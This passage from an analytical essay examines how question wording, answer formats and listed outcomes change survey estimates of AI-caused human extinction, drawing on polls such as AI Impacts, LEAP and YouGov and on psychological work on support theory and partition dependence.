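Some of the changes in people's estimates had little to do with the quality of the arguments. One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

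The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as an example. Their own initial estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so, as one reader suggested, many people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

People's estimates also depended on how they answered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Those who clicked buttons gave substantially lower starting estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thinks this is because two of the buttons were labelled "<1%" and "1-5%", which made low answers more noticeable and more acceptable.

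Part of the difference could also come from the arithmetic. To calculate the average change, AI Impacts treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which puts the 5–25% button at about 11% rather than its midpoint of 15%. If AI Impacts used the same conversion for the starting estimates, that would have lowered the average for the buttons, whatever probabilities people had in mind.

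People who used sliders changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Some of the apparent changes of mind were therefore just imprecise slider placement.

AI Impacts calls this a "small and scrappy poll", done without careful analysis or error checking. No group gave two estimates without reading something in between, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. The difference between the median of 11% here and the 2% from the college graduates doesn't show that the public had become more worried, because AI Impacts told people to assume very advanced AI, counted disempowerment as well as extinction, and set no date.

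### "Go extinct" and "be wiped out"

Changing the word for the disaster seems to make little difference. In July 2018, a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, how likely humans were to disappear within 50, 100 and 500 years. Some people read "go extinct" and others read "be wiped out". The questions covered any cause and did not mention AI. The 395 people in the analysis gave median answers of 1%, 5% and 20%, and answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings.

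The intern pooled the two groups without giving separate averages or explaining how people ended up in each. Answers to the 100-year question averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so with about 200 people in each group, a real difference of three or four points between the averages would probably have gone unnoticed. Both phrases also name the same terrible outcome, so this was a much smaller change than adding a good outcome.

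Respondents' median confidence in their 50-year estimate was surprisingly high, at 80 on a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). Yet 49 people volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never think about human extinction, so people can apparently feel sure of an estimate without having thought about the question before.

One reason for the survey was a strange result from 2017, when Spencer Greenberg asked people on the same platform about extinction within 50 years. Two samples of more than 200 people each read identical wording, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a hundred-thousandfold difference. The means across Greenberg's studies stayed between 11% and 18%.

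When many people choose very small numbers and many others choose large ones, a small change in who answers can shift the median from one cluster to the other while barely changing the mean.

This also matters for the "1 in X" result. Suppose five people answer 1 in 100 million, 1 in 50 million, 1 in 15 million, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. Their median is 1 in 15 million, but their mean is 12%. When the median falls to a tiny number, at least half of the group gave tiny numbers, but the people who had been very worried may still be worried.

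Medians have been much steadier when people give percentages. The median was 5% for extinction within 100 years in the 2018 survey, and 5% for extinction by 2100 among the college graduates. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also found a median of 5% for extinction this century in each of two American samples, but a median of 15% among 143 people in China. The "1 in X" answers suggest that the agreement on 5% across these four American or mostly British and American samples may reflect how people habitually answer percentage questions rather than a settled public opinion. Coleman and colleagues warn that such estimates could depend heavily on the exact wording.

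### Recent experiments on reading about AI

Recent randomised experiments on AI have mostly kept the questions the same and varied what people read before answering. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest set, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in the US and the UK across three experiments in 2024. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. In each experiment, people then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, so the questions covered both good and bad outcomes even though the reading was one-sided.

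Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The rise in the third experiment was about 6% of the range of the short scale and 3% of the range of the long one. The apparent strength of an effect can therefore depend on the answer scale, even in an experiment with thousands of people.

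The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so its ratings are not probabilities that AI will cause them. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed up likelihood with impact, and therefore added separate questions, including one on how likely each outcome was within ten years. For that question, they report in the main text that the existential headlines had inconsistent effects across experiments on answers about immediate harms, but they don't report there the effect on answers about existential risks.

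The regressions in the main text also don't report how the headlines about benefits affected the rated likelihood of catastrophe. That effect would be the most useful number for comparing one-sided with balanced questions, and anyone could calculate it from the public data. If reading five stories about the benefits of AI barely changes the rating, a few words about a good outcome in a survey question probably won't change it much either. A large drop in the rating would make it more plausible that the wording of the question matters.

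*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a similar design, in which groups read different articles but answer the same questions. It measures people's views before and after they read a briefing packet. One group gets a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks, which the researchers included to check whether a single reading session can shift views of AI at all.

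### Worry and policy are different outcomes

Changing the wording or reading material can alter the probability people give without altering what they want done, or vice versa. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. One group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when people chose between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, the two groups' priorities hardly differed (0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3).

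A danger may also seem more important when people are asked about it alone than when they are asked about it among alternatives. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, people ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and just ahead of transport. This is not a clean test, because the samples were separate and agreeing with a statement is easier than ranking. The contrast resembles the one between a one-sided question and a list, but the questions were about priority rather than probability.

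*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. People may ignore a message because they think the danger is unlikely, because it frightens them or because they see nothing they could do, so a weak response is poor evidence of the probability they would give.

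*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) randomised the order of three blocks of questions about regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Three of the six tests for an order effect were statistically significant, but the effects were small and concerned preferences between policies.

Researchers have had the methods for a direct test for years. An earlier American survey, reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, randomly assigned people to read about "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", to see which applications they associated with each term. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) randomly split its panel in half and asked each half about different chatbots, for example Claude for one half and Gemini for the other. But it asked everyone the same question about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, with answers from "very positive" to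 "very negative", and reversed the order of the answers for some respondents.

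## Polls that offer different answers to choose from

Without a direct experiment, the best available evidence comes from published polls, which differ widely in the answers they allow. Some let respondents write their own answers, some give a list of dangers to choose from, and some ask for the probability of one particular disaster. Pollsters also question different people in different years, so differences in results are only weak evidence about the effect of wording.

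Of these polls, the Existential Risk Observatory's gives respondents the least prompting. The organisation tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, and since December 2022 it has asked samples of 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction, without mentioning AI. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put a similar question to 1,452 British adults for the research group Rethink Priorities. They also describe two polls that gave more prompting. YouGov gave people in Britain a list of threats to choose from, and Rethink Priorities asked Americans directly for the probability that AI will cause extinction.

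| Poll | Task | Does the question name AI? | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, US, December 2022 | List three possible causes of extinction within 100 years | No | 7% of people named it |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | List the three likeliest causes of extinction within 100 years | No | 9% of people named it |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Pick up to three causes from a menu | Yes, among other threats | About 17% of people chose it |
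| Rethink Priorities, US | Give the probability that AI causes extinction before 2100 | Yes, on its own | Median about 15%, commonest answer about 1% |

None of the four mentions a good outcome.

### What a prompt adds

About twice as many people chose AI from YouGov's list as wrote it in on the British open survey, and the real effect of offering a list may be larger. Nine in ten people in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's percentages suggest that most people picked only two. Fewer picks should lower the figure for every threat, and climate change did fall, from 58% in the open survey to 38% in YouGov's, but AI still rose. AI's share of all the answers given rose from roughly 3% to more than 8%.

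Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The list creates some of the recorded concern if the first explanation is right, while an open question misses some existing concern if the second is right.

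The order of the threats changed much less than the percentages. In both British polls, AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and objects from space.

An open question is probably most useful for following one population over time. The Existential Risk Observatory found that 7% of its American samples named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey. With 300 people in each sample, chance could explain the step from 12% to 15%, but not the whole rise from 7% to 24%. The observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own, since some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. When it also asked for probabilities, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk. Almost anyone will answer a direct question about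 probability, including people who had no opinion until they read it.

### Why a share of people is not a probability

YouGov's 17% and Rethink Priorities' median of 15% are close only by coincidence. Suppose everyone in one country thinks that nuclear war, climate change and pandemics each have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, and that AI has an 8% chance. If a pollster asks them for the three most likely causes, nobody will name AI. In a second country, everyone gives AI a 0.01% chance and every other threat even less. Everyone there will name AI, although they give it a probability 800 times lower than people in the first country do.

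Rethink Priorities (2023) asked both kinds of question in a single poll of 2,444 Americans. Asked to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. But 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, so at least four fifths of that group must have thought something else was a more likely cause.

Limiting people to three causes can also distort comparisons between groups. In the British open survey, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. They were also much less likely to name climate change, so they may have had a choice left over for AI.

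Questions that use words such as "likely" come closer to measuring a probability, but the answers depend on the deadline. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 without setting a time limit, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities set deadlines, and 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10 years. The two pollsters also used different answer labels, so the deadlines may not fully explain the lower figures.

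Even polls that ask for the same percentage can get very different answers. The college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while Rethink Priorities' American sample gave 15% for practically the same event. Neither question mentioned a good outcome, but the samples and questionnaires differed in other ways, and those differences were evidently enough to make one median seven times the other.

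### Good and bad outcomes in one question

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans what the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence on humanity would be in the long run. Their *Topline questionnaire* has nearly the same five outcomes as the AI Impacts list, but people chose one instead of dividing 100% among them. About 5% chose "extremely good", 21% "on balance good", 21% neutral, 22% "on balance bad" and 12% "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 18% said they didn't know.

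The 12% is again a share of people. Someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a wonderful future has no obvious answer to choose, and may well pick one of the good ones. The list also leans slightly towards the bad outcomes, because it gives an example only for the worst one.

Zhang and Dafoe had already asked each respondent about five global risks picked at random from a list of fifteen. The 573 people who got the item on AI answered a one-sided question about how likely AI was to cause widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment within ten years. About 47% of them put the chance at 40% or more, whereas 34% of the full sample expected high-level machine intelligence to have a bad overall impact. This gap doesn't show the effect of leaving out good outcomes, because the two questions were about different levels of technology, and AI could cause widespread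 harm within a decade and still do more good than harm in the long run.

Answers can also vary widely between polls that name both sides. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 48% said more good, 31% more harm and 19% about equal amounts. Two months earlier, Monmouth University had asked 805 Americans a similar question, and 9% said more good, 41% more harm and 46% about equal amounts.

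Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way no longer had to choose between a strong statement and "equal". But the finer gradations cannot fully explain why it found more optimists than Monmouth did. Its neutral share was 27 points lower than Monmouth's, and if all 27 points had gone to "more good" in Monmouth's poll, that answer would have reached only 36%, still below the share Rethink Priorities found. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Both polls mentioned good and harm in the question, yet the share of optimists differed by a factor of five.

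A more recent poll can be used to compare optimism with the probability of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years, much as Pew did in its 2026 survey. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 42% of the public expected a positive impact, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

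In the next wave of LEAP, which was about risks, respondents estimated the probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Superforecasters, the group with the most optimists, thus also gave the highest probability of serious harm. An event that kills 50 people is far from extinction, but this pattern is a reason not to treat a good-or-bad question as a substitute for a question about a specific disaster.

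### The Harvard audience and the AI researchers

Two polls that seem to ask the same question can differ in many ways. Although both groups answered one-sided questions, the median answer was 50% among the audience at Harvard in March 2026 before the talk, as coded in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

The answer ranges probably account for a small part of the gap. The audience chose among seven ranges, and the lowest two were "under 5%" and "5–20%". An AI researcher whose answer was exactly 5% would have to choose the second, which counts as 12.5% in the analysis. The ranges alone could therefore have raised the researchers' median from 5% to 12.5%. Ranges can also exaggerate changes. After the talk, the audience's median rose by 20 points, from one range to the next, while the mean rose by only 6 points.

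The added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" could matter more. Take an invented respondent who sees a 70% chance that governments will restrain the companies. She puts the risk at 5% if they do and 50% if they don't. Her answer to the original question should be

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%,

but her answer to the Harvard version should be 50%.

The audience is probably the largest cause. The talk was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 89 of about 180 attendees are in the main analysis. The survey also included a statement that pollsters had used word for word elsewhere, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Because the wording was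 identical, it can't explain the gap of more than 50 points between the audience and undergraduates at the same university, though two years of progress in AI may have contributed.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

A dispute over an early LEAP question shows the problem with options that don't fit everyone's view. In the summer of 2025, participants read long descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress in AI by the end of 2030. The scenarios described AI's capabilities, not whether AI turns out well or badly for humanity. Participants could not answer "none of these". Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes.

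Yarrow Bouchard, whose criticism began the dispute, thought the slow scenario described far too much progress for the bottom of a scale, and suspected that it raised people's forecasts. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" covered anything slower too. Some participants thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Murphy also argued that adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, but agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching".

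Murphy's defence is logically sound, since someone who expects no progress can still say that "slow" is the closest match. But it is less convincing as an account of how people answer, because they can infer from the label what the survey's designers regard as a cautious forecast. The scenario has proved more realistic than Bouchard expected, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that by May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Even a realistic scenario can influence people's answers, however.

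The second criticism was about what the numbers meant. LEAP asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The institute nevertheless reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

The pseudonymous writer titotal explains why this was a mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. The average share she should expect is

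0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%.

She should write 30%, although she believes 25%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would correspond to a belief of about 16%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average. If it penalised the absolute error instead, she should write 10%, because that is the share she thinks most likely.

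Few people are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others gave the probability of each scenario instead. If so, the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and correcting the label would not separate them.

The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger added that a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what other experts will say. titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable, but pointed out that two people can give the same answer for different reasons. One may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, while the other may think the panel will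 vote at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel.

People can also misjudge what others believe. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans what share of the population thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. Their average guess was 18%, twice the actual 9%.

Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

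In 2026 the institute also asked experts for forecasts conditional on the scenarios, which avoids the problem with vote shares. In the wave on risks, the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. For the following wave, on benefits, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress.

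Together, these two waves nearly form a set of paired questions, covering both large benefits and large harms. However, the panel received the questions about risks about a month before those about benefits, so nobody can tell from the results whether experts who had just been thinking about longer lives would have put the chance of a catastrophe below 10%.

LEAP could answer this kind of question by randomising what participants see. In the exchange with Bouchard in November 2025, Murphy wrote that the panel's surveys already included tests of framing and that the institute would share more about them. The institute's summaries of the three waves from April to July 2026 report no such tests, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published results from any framing tests.

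## How the list of outcomes changes the probability of each

Polls can show that different questions get different answers, but they seldom show why. Psychologists have studied the reasons since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI, such as why a car won't start or what is wrong with a patient. Their experiments suggest two reasons why people should give disaster a higher probability when asked only about disaster than when the question also lists good outcomes. First, people tend to neglect possibilities that a question doesn't name. Second, people who are unsure tend to spread their probability evenly over the categories they see.

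If respondents give a bad outcome a higher probability mainly because they neglect the good ones, survey writers should be able to lower that probability just by naming some good outcomes in the question. If the main cause is that respondents spread probability evenly across the answer boxes, the good outcomes need boxes of their own.

### Support theory

In probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability.

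According to the theory, a person first weighs the evidence for a description A. The strength of that evidence is its support, s(A). The person then does the same for the alternative, B, and the judged probability of A is its share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support can come from data, such as the local homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student matches the stereotype of an engineer (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*).

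The theory also assumes that unpacking a description usually raises its support. Unpacking means naming the separate ways in which a broad outcome could happen. If H is homicide, H₁ is homicide by an acquaintance and H₂ is homicide by a stranger, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

"Homicide" has at most as much support as "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger". The longer description, in turn, has at most as much support as the two kinds of homicide get in total when a person weighs each one separately. The longer description may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or draw their attention to cases they already knew about.

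In the formula, unpacking A raises s(A), which makes A seem more likely. Unpacking B raises only s(B), in the denominator, which makes A seem less likely. In the extinction-only question, A is an extinction-level outcome and B is everything else, unnamed. The AI Impacts list unpacks B into four outcomes, two of them good, so the formula predicts that an extinction-level outcome will seem less likely on the list than in the extinction-only question.

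Take an invented researcher whose support for the worst outcome is 10. Her support for the other four outcomes would total 100 if she weighed each of them separately, but she gives them only half of that when nobody names them. Her answer to the extinction-only question is

10 / (10 + 50) = 17%,

and her answer on the list is

10 / (10 + 100) = 9%.

She has learned nothing about extinction in between. The calculation also doesn't depend on two of the named outcomes being good. Naming four neutral or mildly bad outcomes would lower her answer just as much if she would otherwise have neglected them to the same degree.

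Koehler and colleagues tested how much people discount possibilities that a question doesn't name. They told 115 people at Stanford that a student was definitely majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and mentioned one course the student had taken. Participants gave the probability of each major in a separate question, mixed in with other questions. The four answers for a course should add up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people had a total of 100% or less.

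The totals were also higher for courses that many social scientists take, such as statistics, than for courses like modern physics. Statistics made all four majors look plausible, so people gave each one a high probability when they considered it by itself. Koehler and colleagues concluded that people give less weight to the unnamed alternatives when the named one has strong support. If AI researchers do the same, one-sided wording would inflate the answers of worried researchers more than those of sceptics, which would raise the mean more than the median.

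### Doctors with short and long lists

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, ran an experiment that comes close to varying the number of outcomes in a sum-to-100 list. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half, chosen at random, divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest divided it among the same three options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

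Logically, the probability of the three extra diagnoses should have come from "none of the above", which covered them on the short list. But "none of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, while the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" together averaged 69% on the long one. The extra 19 points came from the two diagnoses on both lists, one of which, gastroenteritis, fell from 31% to 16%.

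The probability given to ectopic pregnancy fell much less. Since the answers had to total 100%, its average must have been about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one. Perhaps appendicitis and the other added diagnoses were closer alternatives to gastroenteritis than to ectopic pregnancy. In an AI survey, the fall in the probability of "extremely bad" could likewise depend on which outcomes the list adds as well as how many.

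The doctors with the short list may have forgotten about a diagnosis, but forgetting can hardly explain the results of a second experiment. In it, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%.

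Heart specialists know that patients can survive, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention. They argue that the physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about. This experiment is more relevant to AI researchers, who know that AI might turn out fine. Unlike answers to a survey about extinction, the physicians' estimates can also be checked against a record. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

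Another explanation is that people may take the question itself as a hint that the outcome is reasonably likely, since otherwise nobody would ask. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but give three reasons it cannot be the whole explanation. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were assessing other outcomes. Other studies found the same effect when participants knew that the possibility they were asked about had been chosen at random. Finally, a hint should raise answers even when there are only two possible outcomes, but medical students' average estimates of the same patient's chances of dying and surviving in hospital added up to 99%.

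A respondent who reads a question about human extinction can reasonably infer that somebody takes the possibility seriously, and this hint is harder to dismiss in a survey about AI. Thomas Dietterich made a similar point when he complained that such questions promote the idea of extinction.

Naming possibilities can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and asked whether they would order a brain scan. When the description gave only sinusitis as an example of a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

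### The pull of an equal split

The early experiments on this subject used fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked novices and experts why a car might fail to start. Some people saw a tree with many branches, such as "dead battery" and "ignition system", while others saw a tree with some of these branches removed, so that the causes on them now belonged under "all other causes".

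All of the missing branches' probability should have gone to "all other causes", but some of it went to the branches that remained. If the same happened in an AI survey, replacing the two good outcomes on a list with "anything else" would raise the probabilities respondents gave to the bad outcomes.

Most researchers explained the result much as support theory does, by saying that unlisted outcomes are "out of sight, out of mind". Fox and Robert Clemen doubted that this fully explained it. They asked people which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. Changing "a school other than Wharton" to "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" did not raise the probability people gave. Giving each of these schools its own answer line significantly raised the total for schools other than Wharton.

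Everyone in the study presumably knew about Harvard and Stanford already, so the number of answers made the difference, not the reminder that these universities exist. By analogy, adding "AI might also lead to great human flourishing" to the extinction-only question might change the probability respondents give to extinction very little, because they already know that. Listing flourishing as a separate answer might change it much more.

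Fox and Clemen propose that people start from an ignorance prior, the equal split across the listed outcomes that someone with no information would give. People then adjust the split to fit what they know, but not far enough, so their answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence.

A simple formula captures the idea:

answer = w/n + (1 − w)q.

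Here n is the number of categories and q is the probability the person would give if the format had no influence. The weight w is how strongly the equal split influences the answer, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who has no other basis for an answer. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a model of the same kind, which adds a term for the evidence to a term for the equal split.

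Suppose a researcher believes that the chance of an extinction-level outcome is 5%, and w is 0.2. The extinction-only question has two categories, so her answer is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%.

On a list of five outcomes, assuming that "extremely bad" means the same thing to her, it is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

The formula takes no account of whether the other categories are good or bad. A five-part list can even raise the answer. If the categories were extinction through loss of control, extinction through war, extinction through an engineered disease, extinction in some other way and no extinction, four of the five would be extinction. Her total for extinction would be

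0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%.

Fox and Clemen found a similar pattern among specialists. They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study and practise decision analysis, how many members the society would have in five years. Half gave probabilities for five ranges, of which only the last was above 1,000. The other half also had five ranges, but four were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

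In the formula, the equal split for "more than 1,000" was 20% in the first group and 80% in the second. The equal splits differed by 60 percentage points and the answers by 15, so w is 0.25 for these respondents, who knew the society and worked with probabilities for a living. Their underlying belief would be about 9%.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, by Fox and Clemen, reports five such studies. The bias toward giving each listed outcome the same probability weakens as people know more about the subject, though it affects even top experts in decision analysis. It is unclear what counts as knowledge in the case of AI, because even people who train language models, who know far more about AI than most, have never seen a species lose control of its machines.

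### Wording alone can suggest the categories

A question's wording can suggest a partition of the outcomes without listing them. In experiments published in 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked University of Chicago students about the following week's weather. Some gave the probability that the temperature on Sunday would be higher than on any other day. Others gave the probability that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two outcomes (Sunday will be hottest, or it won't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. The median answer was 30% to the first question and 15% to the second, which is close to the one in seven (about 14%) that Sunday would get if every day were equally likely.

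*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated four studies whose original samples were small, with between 42 and 144 people each. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online for the repeat and chose their main analyses in advance. The last column gives an estimate of w for each question, calculated from their results by dividing the difference between the two mean answers by the difference between the two equal splits.

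| Event | Equal split suggested by each wording | Mean answers | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% or 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% or 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 large companies | 50% or 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day of the week is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
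| An applicant gets a job when 10 of 100 applicants will | 50% or 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference could easily be chance, and the evidence for the lacrosse one is weak. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), an editor's assessment of the study, describes the replication as successful overall, with weaker effects than in the original.

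The IBM question is the most like a question about extinction, in that a low answer seems natural, and its wording had the smallest effect. About 41% of people answered 8% or less whichever wording they saw, probably because they had divided the chances among the thirty companies without being prompted. AI researchers may likewise have kept the list's five outcomes in mind when they reached the extinction-only question.

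In the 2003 study, 23% of people preferred a bet on one company's shares to a guaranteed $10 when the wording suggested two categories, and 11% did when it suggested thirty. Ding and Feldman found no such effect on choices (21% and 24%), although nobody in their study won real money.

### Fitting the model to the AI researchers' answers

The formula can reproduce the AI researchers' means from 2023, which were 16.2% on the plain extinction-only question and 9% for "extremely bad" on the list. With two categories and then five,

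16.2% = w × 50% + (1 − w)q

9% = w × 20% + (1 − w)q.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 7.2% = w × 30%, so w is 0.24. Substituting that into the second line gives a q of about 5.5%. If this is right, AI researchers believe on average that the chance is about 5.5%, and both questions overstate it, the one-sided question by much more.

The pull is almost the same as among the decision analysts, and the belief is close to the researchers' median of 5%. But this is weak evidence for the formula, which can hardly fail to fit when it has two unknowns and only two numbers to match. The two questions also differed in meaning and position, not only in their categories.

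The 2022 survey shows how unstable the estimates are. Its means were 15.7% and 14%, which give a w of 0.06 and a q of about 14%. If both years' results were exact, the influence of the equal split (w) would have quadrupled within about a year, while the underlying belief (q) fell by more than half. Chance could explain much of this, because the 2022 sample was small and a change of three points in its mean for extinction would change w by 0.1. If so, a single year's figures are a poor basis for correcting the answers.

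Support theory fits the 2023 means just as well. Suppose the list shows people's relative support for the outcomes, so that "extremely bad" has 9 and the other four have 91 together. The extinction-only question would produce 16.2% if people gave the unnamed outcomes about half of their support:

9 / (9 + 0.51 × 91) = 16.2%.

If this explanation is right, the list corrects the neglect, so 9% is a better estimate of what researchers believe than the 5.5% implied by the equal-split model. We can't determine which explanation is right from the means alone.

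The medians cause trouble for both explanations. If every researcher had a w of 0.24, even someone who thought extinction impossible would have answered

0.24 × 50% = 12%

on the extinction-only question. In fact at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. Support theory with the same discount for everyone does a little better, but it turns a 5% on the list into 9%, and the median did not move at all. Rounding might hide a change from 5% to 7%, but a researcher at 9% would more naturally round up to 10%.

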